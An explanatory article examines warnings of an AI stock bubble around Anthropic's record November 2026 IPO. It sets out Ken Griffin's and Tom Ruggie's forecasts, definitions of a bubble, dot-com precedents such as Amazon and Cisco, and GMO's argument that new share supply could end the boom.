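# Warnings of an AI bubble before Anthropic's stock market listing in October 2026

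## Anthropic's share sale and what people mean by a bubble

Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that write software, answer questions and carry out office work. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The sale raised about $81 billion, more than any previous IPO. In October, while Anthropic was preparing the sale, the hedge fund founder Ken Griffin said that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. Tom Ruggie, who runs an advisory firm for wealthy families in Florida, said that the coming listings would create one. Whether they were right depends partly on Anthropic's business and partly on the meaning of "bubble", which people often use in different ways.

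Anthropic sells mainly to other companies, which make up 80% of its business according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. The same article forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most customers pay by the amount they use. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 30, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. Many of these customers have made no long-term commitment to keep buying.

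The company wants outside capital because computing is expensive and it has to order capacity years ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's accounts, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. The company also had roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, meaning contracts that oblige it to pay for chips, data centres or cloud services in future years. One equipment lease comes to about $125 billion of rent over five years. The IPO money and the cash on hand together cover about a quarter of the commitments, so future customers or investors have to supply the rest.

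A stock market listing helps with the second of those. SiliconANGLE (2026) expected it to make infrastructure easier to finance and to give early backers a way to sell. The higher the share price, the less of the company existing owners give up to raise a given sum. Raising $81 billion takes a little over 5% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but would have taken more than 8% at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. So if AI shares were overpriced in November, Anthropic was among those who gained, at the expense of the buyers.

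### From confidential draft to first trade

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Anthropic raises $65 billion from private investors at a $965 billion valuation |
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its prospectus |
| June 12 | SpaceX begins trading after raising $75 billion |
| October 14 | Anthropic holds an investor day in San Francisco |
| October 26 | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly |
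| November 10 | Formal meetings with investors begin, with a price range of $70 to $78 a share |
| November 18 | Anthropic sets the final price at $83 |
| November 19 | Trading begins |

Anthropic's last valuation before the listing process came from its private round in May. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that round alongside the June filing. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In a private round, a few large investors negotiate that price with the company. An IPO takes several steps and sets the price through something closer to an auction.

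A company considering a listing first sends a draft prospectus, which discloses its accounts and risks, to the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The draft stays confidential while SEC staff review it and ask for changes, and the company can still decide not to list. Anthropic (2026) said its June draft gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. During this stage a company may also privately gauge large investors' interest, as Anthropic did at its investor day on October 14, where it reported its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic’s $2 trillion IPO pitch meets slower growth* (Mark, 2026) reports that some attendees came away talking of a valuation near $1.5 trillion, compared with the $2 trillion bankers had suggested.

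Then the prospectus becomes public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26 and has blanks for the price range and the number of shares. It also carries a standard warning that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares. The SEC's staff check whether a company has disclosed what the law requires and leave buyers to judge the price, so a company can pass the review and still sell its shares for far more than they are worth.

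Next comes the roadshow, a round of meetings at which managers present the company to funds that might buy shares. During it, the banks running the sale collect orders showing how many shares each fund would take and at what price. US rules require the prospectus to be public for at least 15 days before the roadshow starts, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explained, and Anthropic waited exactly 15. Anthropic (2026) opened the roadshow by offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Even the top of that range valued the company at only about $1.4 trillion, and Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that AI stocks were selling off at the time.

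Demand must have been strong, because both the price and the number of shares went up. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) announced a final price of $83 for 980 million shares, and the SEC declared the filing effective, which made the sale legal. The offering raised $81 billion, compared with the roughly $64 billion it would have raised at the top of the original range. Nearly all of the money went to Anthropic, since existing shareholders supplied only 24 million of the shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the resulting valuation at about $1.5 trillion.

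Only investors who received shares from the banks paid $83. Everyone else had to buy on the exchange the next day, where the first trade was at $111.50. The price reached $114.99, enough to value the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close, while a fund that paid $83 had gained 17%. Anthropic would have raised some $13 billion more if it had sold at the closing price. Some gap is normal, because banks usually price an IPO a little low to make sure it sells.

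SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had listed five months earlier, selling $75 billion of shares, the record that Anthropic broke. It counts as an AI listing because SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out that three American companies might list at more than $1 trillion within the year, when no company had ever done so on an American exchange. OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, but SpaceX and Anthropic together sold more than $150 billion of shares in under six months. Ruggie worried about the buyers in such listings and expected a "feeding frenzy" among people afraid of missing out.

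### Two definitions of a bubble

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. An investor can estimate those profits, count the distant and doubtful ones for less than the near and safe ones, and add them up. On the usual definition, a bubble is a rise that carries prices well beyond that sum. (Anthropic's shares are a slightly odd claim of this sort. Its directors have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public mission, so they may lawfully choose a smaller profit, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.)

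The economist Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices, used a stricter definition. In his prize lecture he defined a bubble as an irrational strong rise in price that implies a predictable strong fall. A steep rise followed by a collapse doesn't qualify if nobody could have known beforehand that the collapse was likely. Fama doubted that anyone had shown such predictions to be reliable, so he doubted that bubbles exist.

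An invented example shows why a price is not enough to identify a bubble under either definition. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. Its profits will make each share worth $300 if it comes to dominate its market, but only $20 if rivals catch up. To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores the cost of waiting.

If the true chance of dominance is 40%, the share is worth 0.4 × $300 plus 0.6 × $20, or $132, so it is cheap at $100. If the chance is 10%, the share is worth $48, and buyers are paying more than double its value. The market price is $100 in both cases. That price is fair if the chance is about 29%, and reasonable people could argue for years about whether the real figure is 15% or 40%.

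The price history does not help much either. Suppose the share stood at $25 a year ago. That price made sense if the chance of dominance then looked like 2%, and the fourfold rise since would be a reasonable response to good news about the product. But a mania could equally have produced the same chart.

A crash afterwards is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. In the 40% case the share was a bargain, yet it was more likely than not to lose four fifths of its value. In the 10% case buyers overpaid badly, but they still had a one in ten chance of tripling their money. Fama's test applies here because someone who knew the chance was 10% could have predicted that buyers would lose about half their money on average. Showing that somebody did know the odds would require a rule for spotting overpriced shares in advance and a long record of cases in which it worked, and one company's share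 price, before or after a fall, is only a single case.

The first day of trading in Anthropic's shares fits this picture fairly well. The company's valuation changed by more than a third between the offer price and the day's high, and its prospects can hardly have changed that much overnight. A commentator quoted by CBS News attributed the swings to the company's enormous potential and to "wildly different opinions" about its future profits. When the range of plausible outcomes is that wide, a small change in how likely each one seems changes the valuation a lot, whether or not there is a bubble.

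AI could be a bubble even if it works, contrary to a common argument, because competition can shrink sellers' profits without making the product less useful. For example, a tool might save its users $100 billion a year and cost $20 billion a year to run. A lone seller might charge $50 billion and keep $30 billion as profit, which would make it worth $600 billion at 20 times yearly profit. If rivals then offered equally good tools and the price fell to $22 billion, profit would shrink to $2 billion and all the sellers together would be worth $40 billion. The tool would be as useful as before, and its users would keep $78 billion of the savings instead of $50 billion, but shareholders who had paid the $600 billion would have lost 93% of it. Something like this happened to many internet companies after 2000, when their shares collapsed while internet use kept growing.

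### Three claims that headlines merge

Much of the coverage in October and November conflated three claims: that an AI bubble already exists, that one will form, and that Anthropic in particular is overpriced. Griffin made the first claim, while Ruggie rejected it and made the second. "Some people think we're in one right now. I personally don't," Ruggie said in *AI IPO wave will inflate a bubble, warns advisor* (Cohen, 2026). The investors who left the October meeting talking of $1.5 trillion were making a judgment close to the third claim, about one company at one price, and may have had no opinion on AI shares in general.

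A person can hold any of these views without the others. Ruggie expected a bubble but also predicted that Anthropic would be "the most successful public company perhaps ever". Someone else might think that the AI sector as a whole is reasonably priced but Anthropic is overpriced, for example because its customers can easily switch to a rival. Or the overpriced companies might mostly be others, such as chip makers or data centre owners, while Anthropic is fairly priced.

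The headline of Katz (2026), *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, is an example of this mixing. A high offer price shows that large funds wanted the shares, but buyers are eager in a bubble too, so their demand is not evidence against one. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst quoted by Stan, made a similar leap when he called the launch a critical step in reassuring the market about AI's potential. But confidence in the sector fell on the day Anthropic's shares rose 17%, as worries about AI helped push the main American stock indexes to seven-month lows.

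The claims also need different evidence. An argument that a bubble exists has to compare the prices of many AI companies with the profits they can plausibly earn between them, given that they compete for the same customers. An argument that Anthropic is overpriced can rest on its own accounts and contracts. Ruggie's forecast is the hardest to check for now, because he expected another 12 to 18 months of strong gains before the trouble, which puts the test between October 2027 and April 2028.

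## Ken Griffin: a bubble that accompanies a real transformation

Griffin's warning about a bubble was one remark in a fairly optimistic interview on Tuesday, October 20, 2026, six days before Anthropic's prospectus became public. He spoke at the Future of Global Markets conference in New York, which his own business hosted. Bloomberg supplied only the interviewer, Dani Burger, though people often call it a Bloomberg conference. Bloomberg also interviewed him in 2025, and its *Citadel CEO Ken Griffin Talks Trump, AI & The Economy* gives the location as "the Citadel conference in New York". Citadel Securities' *Future of Global Markets 2025 Conference* lists more than 300 senior guests from asset managers, hedge funds, central banks and sovereign wealth funds. If the 2026 audience was similar, it included people who would soon decide whether to buy Anthropic's shares.

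Griffin's exact claim is a little uncertain because English-language reports quote the words "almost certainly" and paraphrase the rest of the sentence. *Ken Griffin详解“AI大跌*, by 龙, gives the fullest account, in Chinese, and reports him as saying that a partial bubble almost certainly exists at this moment. A bubble in some parts of the AI market is a weaker claim than a bubble in all of it. Griffin also hedged the term itself, referring to "these bubbles, if we want to use that word".

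### From the railways to Anthropic's bills

"Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble," Griffin said, as quoted in TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). His main example was the internet boom of 1999 and 2000, and 华尔街见闻's *对冲基金巨头Ken Griffin：AI当然是泡沫，但别忘了当年的亚马逊* reports that he also cited the railways. He recalled that investors in the internet boom put money into fanciful business models before the crash. But the internet went on to change the world, and the surviving companies became "the market leaders for decades to come". Griffin said he wished he had kept his stock in one of them, Amazon.

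This general pattern would have applied just as well in 2024. Griffin's worries in October 2026 had more to do with customers. He said American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from AI models, and were looking at their bills from Anthropic and OpenAI and asking how to make sure they got some productivity in return.

He also said the most capable customers had worked out which tasks justify an expensive model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and which ones an open model (one that anyone may download and run) can do at very low cost. A company that wastes its AI budget may eventually cut it, but a company that uses AI very well may also pay Anthropic less, because it has learned to use a cheaper model wherever that is good enough.

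Burger then cited the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Anthropic could spend $750 billion on computing in the coming years, and asked whether this was in tension with customers cutting their bills. Griffin said it was, and that her question had answered itself. He thinks Anthropic's success depends on showing investors that its technology is essential across industries. Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble* also reports this condition. In drug research, for example, he said every pharmaceutical company would pay whatever it took for Anthropic's models if they really helped to defeat cancer or other deadly diseases. He added that nobody yet knows whether that will happen.

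So Griffin was nearly sure about the sector but undecided about Anthropic, which could be one of the survivors. He hadn't criticized Anthropic's price, although people cited him in November as a critic of it.

### Empty airline seats

Griffin also compared the chips that run AI models with aeroplane seats to explain how a fall in prices might start. An airline pays for the plane, the crew and most of the fuel whether or not a seat is full, so one more passenger costs it almost nothing, and even a $20 ticket for an otherwise empty seat makes money. This works as long as most seats sell at full price. But when airlines have too many seats between them, each has a reason to undercut the others, and fares collapse.

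In 龙's account, Griffin said the same would happen to AI chips if supply ever exceeded demand. The owner has already bought the chip, running it costs little by comparison, and an idle hour, like an empty seat on a departed flight, can't be sold later. He cited the telecoms boom that ended in 2000, when companies laid large amounts of optical cable that nobody needed. Much of it, known as "dark fibre", never carried a signal, and telecoms prices collapsed. He said a similar glut of chips would overturn all the assumptions on which people now invest.

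Some owners were still charging high rents for chips that were five or six years old, but Griffin doubted that this would be possible five or six years later. An investor who values a data centre by assuming rent from a chip's seventh to ninth years may therefore overvalue it. Griffin said more people were becoming unwilling to make the assumptions they had made 12 months earlier.

Griffin's airline comparison depends on supply eventually overtaking demand, and in October it had not. On the day he spoke, Elon Musk said that computing was so scarce that older Nvidia chips were renting for more than newer ones. 东方财富网's *对冲基金一哥：AI“几乎肯定”处于泡沫中 经济剧烈变革通常伴随泡沫* (2026) cites this alongside two other signs of demand from the same day. SpaceX reported quarterly revenue up 161%, and the server maker Super Micro forecast quarterly revenue of at least $18.5 billion, when analysts had expected about $15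 billion. This strong demand does not refute Griffin, because airlines also fill their planes shortly before they order too many new ones. However, he did not say when he expected supply to overtake demand.

### From "garbage" to a golden era

Griffin's opinion of AI changed a lot in a year. At the 2025 edition of the same conference, he compared AI to the early internet and said the dream might take 20 or 30 years to come true, not three to five (Webull's *Ken Griffin Warns AI Boom Could Take Decades, Not Years*). A week or so later, he told another audience that generative AI had its uses, but that "for uncovering alpha it just falls short" (Bloomberg Government's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets*, 2025). Alpha is the return an investor earns beyond the market's return, and his own fund exists to earn it.

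He was harsher at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he called AI "garbage" and said, "Is it hype? Of course." According to 1001rss' *Citadel's CEO on the AI boom*, he also argued that the hype existed to justify enormous spending and that generative tools failed when he tested them for depth.

By May he had changed his mind. At Stanford's business school, Fortune (2026) reported, he described going home one Friday "actually fairly depressed" because he had realised how much AI could now do. In remarks reported by Hedgeweek, he argued that the change was bigger in high-level research and investment analysis than in writing software. A few months earlier, he had found the tools inadequate for such research and analysis.

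Griffin had already voiced much of his October optimism on June 2 at a Goldman Sachs event, though reports of the October interview treated it as new. TechSpot quoted him predicting a "golden era for entrepreneurs", even as AI threatened office jobs and business owners watched their "competitive moats be filled in by bulldozers". (A moat is whatever keeps rivals from taking a company's customers.) The summary that Goldman Sachs (2026) published with the recording of the June event also includes the "golden age" of entrepreneurship and the disappearing moats. It adds a point he seems not to have repeated in October, that the cost of using AI gives some companies a deep new moat. The newer parts of the October interview were the bubble call, the airline comparison and the emphasis on customers' bills.

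Griffin's view of investors changed oddly little. In October 2025 and January 2026, he thought the tools were weak and investors were expecting too much too soon. In October 2026, he thought the tools were powerful but investors were almost certainly still in a bubble. This could mean that he would find a bubble whatever the evidence or, more charitably, that his main worry was always competition reducing sellers' profits, rather than the technology. The second reading fits his remarks about open models and bulldozed moats fairly well.

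### What Griffin has at stake

Griffin did not tell investors to sell, as 东方财富网 explicitly noted. It took his warning to be about prices, not about whether demand for AI is real. If anything, his admission that selling Amazon was a mistake suggests holding.

His businesses' interests do not all favour the same message. Citadel is a hedge fund firm managing $77 billion, according to 赵, in *对冲基金界乔丹”：AI“几乎肯定”目前处于泡沫之中，AI会取代白领但无法取代Citadel*. Hedge funds can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. American funds have to publish their larger shareholdings every quarter but not their bets against shares, so an outsider cannot tell whether Citadel would have gained from a fall. A fund that might buy Anthropic's shares would also prefer to get them at a low price. Citadel Securities, his other main business, is a market maker, which stands ready to buy and sell all day and earns the small gap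 between its buying and selling prices. It therefore does well when trading is heavy, as it is in both booms and crashes.

Griffin had less reason than some rivals to talk AI up. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show and not a strong source, described Citadel as having no exposure to AI labs, unlike the trading firm Jane Street. That was a year before the interview and may have changed. Citadel also uses AI itself. It gave each of its stock researchers an AI assistant in late 2025, so Griffin has some first-hand experience of paying for AI and trying to judge its value.

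Griffin said in October that AI would not replace Citadel's people, because finding an edge in the market depends on human creativity and analysis. This remark deserves less weight than his others. It is hard to reconcile with his view that AI was automating high-level research, and he would be expected to say it because he charges clients for that creativity.

### What the Amazon precedent supports

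Amazon's shares fell 94%, from a close of about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in the autumn of 2001, in the prices of the time. (The veteran investor Jeremy Grantham, whom the writer Jeftovic cites, puts the fall at 92%.) The price then had to rise almost eighteenfold to return to $107, which it did not do until October 2009. Someone who bought at the top waited nearly ten years to get their money back, without allowing for inflation, and for much of that time had little reason to think they ever would.

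Investors who held on longer did very well. At the end of 2024, adjusted for a later share split, Amazon traded at about 41 times its 1999 high, or a gain of 16% a year over 25 years. Jeftovic uses cases like this to argue that avoiding bubbles costs more than sitting through them, and he is right about Amazon.

Investors in 1999 could not know which internet company would turn out to be Amazon. As an invented example, suppose someone put $1 into each of 20 internet companies at the peak, and 19 went bust while the last was Amazon. The $20 would have shrunk to $1 after ten years, then grown to $41 by the end of 2024. Even with one of the best investments in history, the basket would have returned less than 3% a year, while the main index of large American companies rose about fourfold even before dividends. Real baskets contained some middling companies as well as failures.

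Even companies that survived the crash could be poor investments. Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, fits Griffin's description of a survivor because it came through the crash and led its market for decades. But its shares fell by nearly 90% from their high of about $80 in March 2000 and did not close above that high until December 2025. Yahoo also survived, but in 2017 it sold its main internet business for about $4.5 billion, a few percent of the company's peak value. Two of the biggest winners of the following decades were not on the stock market in 1999, because Google did not list until 2004 and Facebook did not yet exist.

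Griffin himself, one of the most successful investors alive, owned Amazon and sold it. He did not say when or at what price. If he could not tell at the time that Amazon was the one to keep, the people who bought Anthropic at $111.50 on its first morning should not assume that they can tell which company to keep now.

If AI makes it easy for newcomers to attack established companies, as his remark about bulldozers suggests, today's AI companies may be vulnerable too, and the market leaders of 2045 may be firms that nobody has founded yet. Griffin gave the best reply in June, when he said that the cost of AI protects those who can afford it. Newcomers would then struggle to match Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, but Anthropic would still have to earn enough to pay for them.

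Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, made a related argument in October 2025. He called the AI boom a "good kind of bubble" because industrial bubbles, unlike the 2008 banking bubble, can leave lasting benefits for society (InvestmentNews, *Jeff Bezos calls AI boom a 'good' bubble*, 2025). This seems right about cables and railways. But society got the cables partly because investors paid for them and lost the money, so investors have little reason to find the argument comforting.

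### Could "almost certainly" turn out to be wrong?

Griffin did not say when a fall would come or how large it would be, so nobody can tell whether the market lows of November 19 were the start of what he had in mind or part of an ordinary bad month. He could say that the bubble grew if AI shares double by 2028, or that it burst if they fall by a third and recover. The "partial" version of the claim is even harder to prove wrong, because a few of the hundreds of AI companies are bound to be badly overpriced.

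The general pattern doesn't help with timing. The internet was already changing the economy in late 1996, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was at about a quarter of the peak it reached in March 2000. An investor who reasoned then that great transformations come with bubbles would have been right but could still have missed more than three years of gains.

Two of Griffin's earlier warnings show how much the verdict depends on when one looks:

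- In November 2017 he compared the enthusiasm for bitcoin to the Dutch tulip mania and said that "these bubbles tend to end in tears", as the South China Morning Post reported. Bitcoin was then a little under $10,000. It nearly doubled within three weeks, fell below $4,000 a year later, and passed $60,000 in 2021. He looked wrong in December 2017, right in December 2018 and wrong again by 2021.
- In November 2021 he saw "real frothiness" in American shares, according to Fortune (2021). That call was well timed. The main index peaked within two months, and by October 2022 it was 23% lower than on the day he spoke. It was back at that level about two years after his warning.

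Two cases fall far short of the long record that Fama's test requires, and he may have made other calls that nobody remembers. Taken literally, "almost certainly" means about a 95% chance.

Others had called AI a bubble before Griffin did. The Daily Upside's *Bubble Fears Surface as Bull Market Turns Three* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Bezos and 54% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought AI was in a bubble. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion the month before, about an eighth of its IPO valuation. Anyone who avoided investing because of that consensus missed most of the rise, but the rise does not show that the consensus was wrong.

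David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, drew a more cautious conclusion from similar history. He was sure that "it's not different this time", meaning that this boom resembled earlier ones, but said he was "not smart enough" to know whether it was a bubble (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). His view is closer to what the precedents can support. They give good reason to expect many AI investments to fail and some share prices to fall a long way, but they don't justify 95% odds that prices were too high on a particular day.

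Griffin could have made his claim about the market testable by predicting, for example, that a specific index of AI shares would fall by half before the end of 2028. His condition for Anthropic is easier to check. If its models are as essential as he thinks they need to be, customers should keep paying Anthropic's prices even when a much cheaper model could do most of the same work.

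## Tom Ruggie and the effect of many large share sales

Tom Ruggie of Destiny Family Office made his forecast on October 7, 2026, about two weeks before Griffin's interview. According to Cohen, he expects AI investments to go "gangbusters" for a while, especially once companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are on the stock market. He expects the "feeding frenzy" that follows to create the bubble, much as in the internet boom.

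Ruggie expects the 12 to 18 months before the trouble to be among the strongest investors have seen, with some falls along the way. He did not say how far prices would drop afterwards. Anthropic's shares could also fall in such a crash, even if the company becomes as successful as he predicts.

Ruggie's main evidence that the bubble had not yet arrived was Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI models. He called its valuation "not out of whack at all" given how fast it was growing. But Nvidia's profits come from other companies' spending on AI, so they could shrink quickly if that spending proves excessive. Ben Inker of the fund manager GMO has the same worry about companies in South Korea and Taiwan that benefit from AI. *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，将共同引爆这轮AI泡沫* quotes him as saying that their profits had risen tenfold and their share prices only sevenfold. GMO still sold some of the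 shares because it doubted that the profits would last.

### Ruggie's plan to sell early

As clients' private holdings reach the stock market, Ruggie will advise them to sell at least enough to recover what they first paid. That may take only 10% of a holding that has grown tenfold, or 5% of one that has grown twentyfold. He also plans to sell 20%, 30% or perhaps 40% of the AI investments in the portfolios he manages. These include shares in the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant technology companies in which his firm has invested heavily.

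Suppose Ruggie sells 30% of a client's $100 of AI shares. If the price then halves, the client has $65 instead of $50, including $30 in cash to buy shares at the lower price. If the price rises by half, the client has $135 instead of $150. Ruggie expects to sell too early and to hear complaints while prices keep rising. He thinks it will be even harder to persuade frightened clients to buy again after a crash.

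Ruggie's business gives him some reason to be optimistic, because it offers clients direct stakes in private companies and a boom in listings lets those clients sell at a profit. But he also said that the best time to buy such stakes had passed, which someone selling them would not normally volunteer. He is acting on his own forecast by cutting back on companies with no realistic chance of a listing or a takeover within 12 to 18 months.

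Every share that Ruggie's clients sell will need a buyer, and so will every share that Anthropic's staff and early investors sell. Staff and early investors still held most of the company after the IPO. Some investors think sales like these will end the boom before the strong months Ruggie expects are over.

### How a small first sale can raise the price

A company usually sells only a small part of itself in an IPO. The shares the public can trade are called the float. SpaceX planned a float of 4%, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's was about 8%.

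Suppose 100 people would each buy at most one share in a new company. The keenest would pay up to $100, the next $99, and so on down to $1. If 10 shares are on sale, the ten keenest people buy them and the price settles at about $91. If 40 shares are on sale, the last one has to go to someone who would pay only $61. The price is then a third lower, although nobody has changed their mind about the company and its profits are the same.

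The pessimists could push the price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. A small float limits this because it leaves few shares to borrow.

Ruggie's feeding frenzy could build on this scarcity. If a famous company listed a small part of its shares and the price jumped, people who missed the gain would look for the next one, and other companies would hurry to list while buyers were eager. The gains would also attract people who don't normally buy shares, so demand would keep growing as long as the supply stayed small.

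Index funds also buy shares regardless of price, because they hold every company in an index, such as the Nasdaq-100, in set proportions and have to buy any company that joins. Fortune (2026) reported that Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, which run several of the main indexes, changed their rules in 2026 so that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could join sooner. The venture investor Tunguz estimated that index funds hold $20 trillion and pointed out that they can't raise cash to buy a new entrant, so they have to sell some of their existing holdings. He thinks these sales could lead to more, because funds that follow price trends would then also sell the companies whose share prices were falling.

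Index funds' first purchases should be small. Many broad indexes weight companies by the value of their float, and Anthropic's was worth about $94 billion at the offer price. That is less than 0.2% of the American stock market, so a fund that covers the whole market could make room for Anthropic by selling less than 0.2% of its other holdings. When lock-ups expire and the float grows, these funds have to buy more, which slightly supports Anthropic's share price and slightly lowers other companies'.

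### GMO's forecast that new shares will end the boom

Three days after Ruggie's interview was published, The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) described Anthropic's plan to raise up to $100 billion as part of a trend that could bring too much stock to market. GMO, a Boston firm that manages more than $80 billion and was co-founded by Jeremy Grantham, soon quantified this concern in its third-quarter letter. In that letter, *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break* (Inker and Pease, 2026) proposed that a rising supply of shares could burst the bubble even if demand for AI did not fade.

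Inker explained his argument on a podcast, which 龙 reported in detail. For decades, American companies have bought back more of their own shares than they issued, which has shrunk the supply by about 1% a year and given the market a steady buyer. But SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could add shares worth 6 to 7.5% of the whole market within about 12 months, through their IPOs and the lock-up expiries that follow. Investors who want these shares will mostly have to sell other shares to pay for them, so prices will fall across the market.

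Inker estimates from history that new listings worth 1% of the market's value lower that year's return by about 4 percentage points. New supply of 6% would therefore lower the return by 24 points, turning a 6% gain into an 18% loss. He expects a fall of 35 to 50% if computing power also goes from scarce to plentiful, a scenario similar to Griffin's comparison with empty airline seats.

The letter predicted that new shares would burst the bubble within 12 to 18 months, the same period that Ruggie expects to be strong. Both men think the listings matter a great deal and that the boom will end badly. They disagree about whether the excitement or the extra shares will affect the market first.

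Inker's rule produces a fall of this size only when he applies it well outside the range of past experience. By his own account, new supply was 2.5 to 4% of the market's value in 1999 and 2000 and had never exceeded 4% in any year. The 6% also seems to include shares that nobody may sell. The American market is worth more than $60 trillion, so 6% of it is more than $3.6 trillion, about the entire value of SpaceX and Anthropic combined.

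Many of those shares belong to owners who may keep them. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, might want the cash, though, since it has been issuing its own shares to pay for data centres. OpenAI's decision to wait until 2027 also spreads out the supply.

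By late November GMO was forecasting a slower decline. The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026) reports the estimate that the extra shares could push the market down 15 to 20% over 30 months. The estimate assumes that holders eventually sell about 35% of SpaceX's shares and 40% of Anthropic's. With SpaceX worth $2 trillion and Anthropic $1.5 trillion, those sales would total $1.3 trillion, or about 2% of the market. If Inker's rule applied to shares actually sold, this would reduce investors' returns by 8 or 9 points. The forecast must therefore include something else, such as OpenAI's listing or a much stronger effect per share.

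GMO would also benefit from being right, because it prefers shares outside the United States and would look good if the American market fell. Its forecasts do have some credibility. Before SpaceX listed, Inker predicted that at least two of the three companies would go public in 2026 and put pressure on the market, as Oninvest reported. Two did. The main index of large American companies then peaked on October 6, the day before Ruggie's forecast, and was about 8% lower by the end of November. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, was about 14% lower.

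These falls fit Inker's theory, but growing doubts about AI profits could also explain them. They don't refute Ruggie, who said to expect pullbacks, but the first two months of the period he expected to be strong have gone badly.

### Do buyers have enough money?

Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida who has studied IPOs for decades, thinks the market can absorb the new shares. In Goldman Sachs' *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), a July podcast, he compared them with the cash that companies pay their shareholders. American public companies have recently paid about $600 billion a year in dividends and spent about $1 trillion a year buying back shares. Shareholders need to reinvest much of this $1.6 trillion.

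SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $180 billion in their IPOs, including the extra shares their banks had an option to buy. That is about a ninth of the yearly cash. Ritter conceded that buybacks would be lower in 2026, partly because some big technology companies had switched to issuing shares.

The investment consultancy Cambridge Associates similarly expected the market to absorb the new shares without major trouble, though it thought investors might trim other holdings to buy them. It relied on a Goldman forecast that companies would issue about $600 billion of shares in 2026, less than 1% of the market's value. Goldman was one of the banks selling Anthropic's shares, which is a reason for some caution about its reassurance. But its strategists also found a more worrying pattern, in which large companies with a float below 10% at the IPO have typically had a float of around 46%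 a year later. That would mean about $1 trillion of extra shares by 2027.

History suggests that the first sales are less of a problem than the later ones. Money raised by new listings peaked at $65 billion in 1999 and $119 billion in 2021, according to Stockopedia's *Market IPO launchpad can accomodate 5 SpaceXes*. The combined total for SpaceX and Anthropic, $180 billion, exceeded both peaks. But it was a smaller share of the American market than the 1999 total, at most 0.3% in 2026 compared with about 0.4% at the end of 1999, when the market was worth roughly $17 trillion.

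A widely cited statistic makes the rise in share issuance look bigger than it was. Net share issuance by American companies outside finance (new shares minus buybacks and other retirements) reached $612.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with minus $602.9 billion in 2023. International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026) notes that the 2026 figure is an annual rate, meaning one quarter's amount multiplied by four. The actual amount for the quarter was about $153 billion, more than half of it from SpaceX's $85.7 billion IPO. The reversal is still real, because issuance was already positive in the first quarter, before SpaceX listed.

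On October 20, McIntyre (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Will Be The Last AI IPO Of 2026, As Industry Collapses* that the AI industry was already "trying to raise money that is no longer there", or at least in short supply. He noted that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was paying up to 13% on new debt, and that the Korean data centre company Elice had lost a third of its value on its first day of trading. A month later, Anthropic sold more shares than it had first offered, at a higher price. Investors had apparently become pickier about AI companies but still had plenty of money for the one they liked best.

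### New shares as a symptom of high prices

A surge in new shares could be a bad sign even if the market absorbs it easily. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, argues that companies know their own business well and like to sell shares when the price is too high. On this view, heavy issuance is a symptom of a bubble, whether or not it later causes a crash.

In December 2025 this argument counted against a bubble. Drawing on Lamont's work, The Irish Times' *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* (2025) noted that American companies were still buying back shares, whereas in 1999 they had issued them in large amounts. It concluded, "Until that flips, the dot-com parallels don't quite hold." That pattern reversed within months. Two days after Anthropic's debut, The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) treated the surge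 in new shares as a possible sign of overpricing, and by the end of the month Lamont was calling it "a symptom of overpricing".

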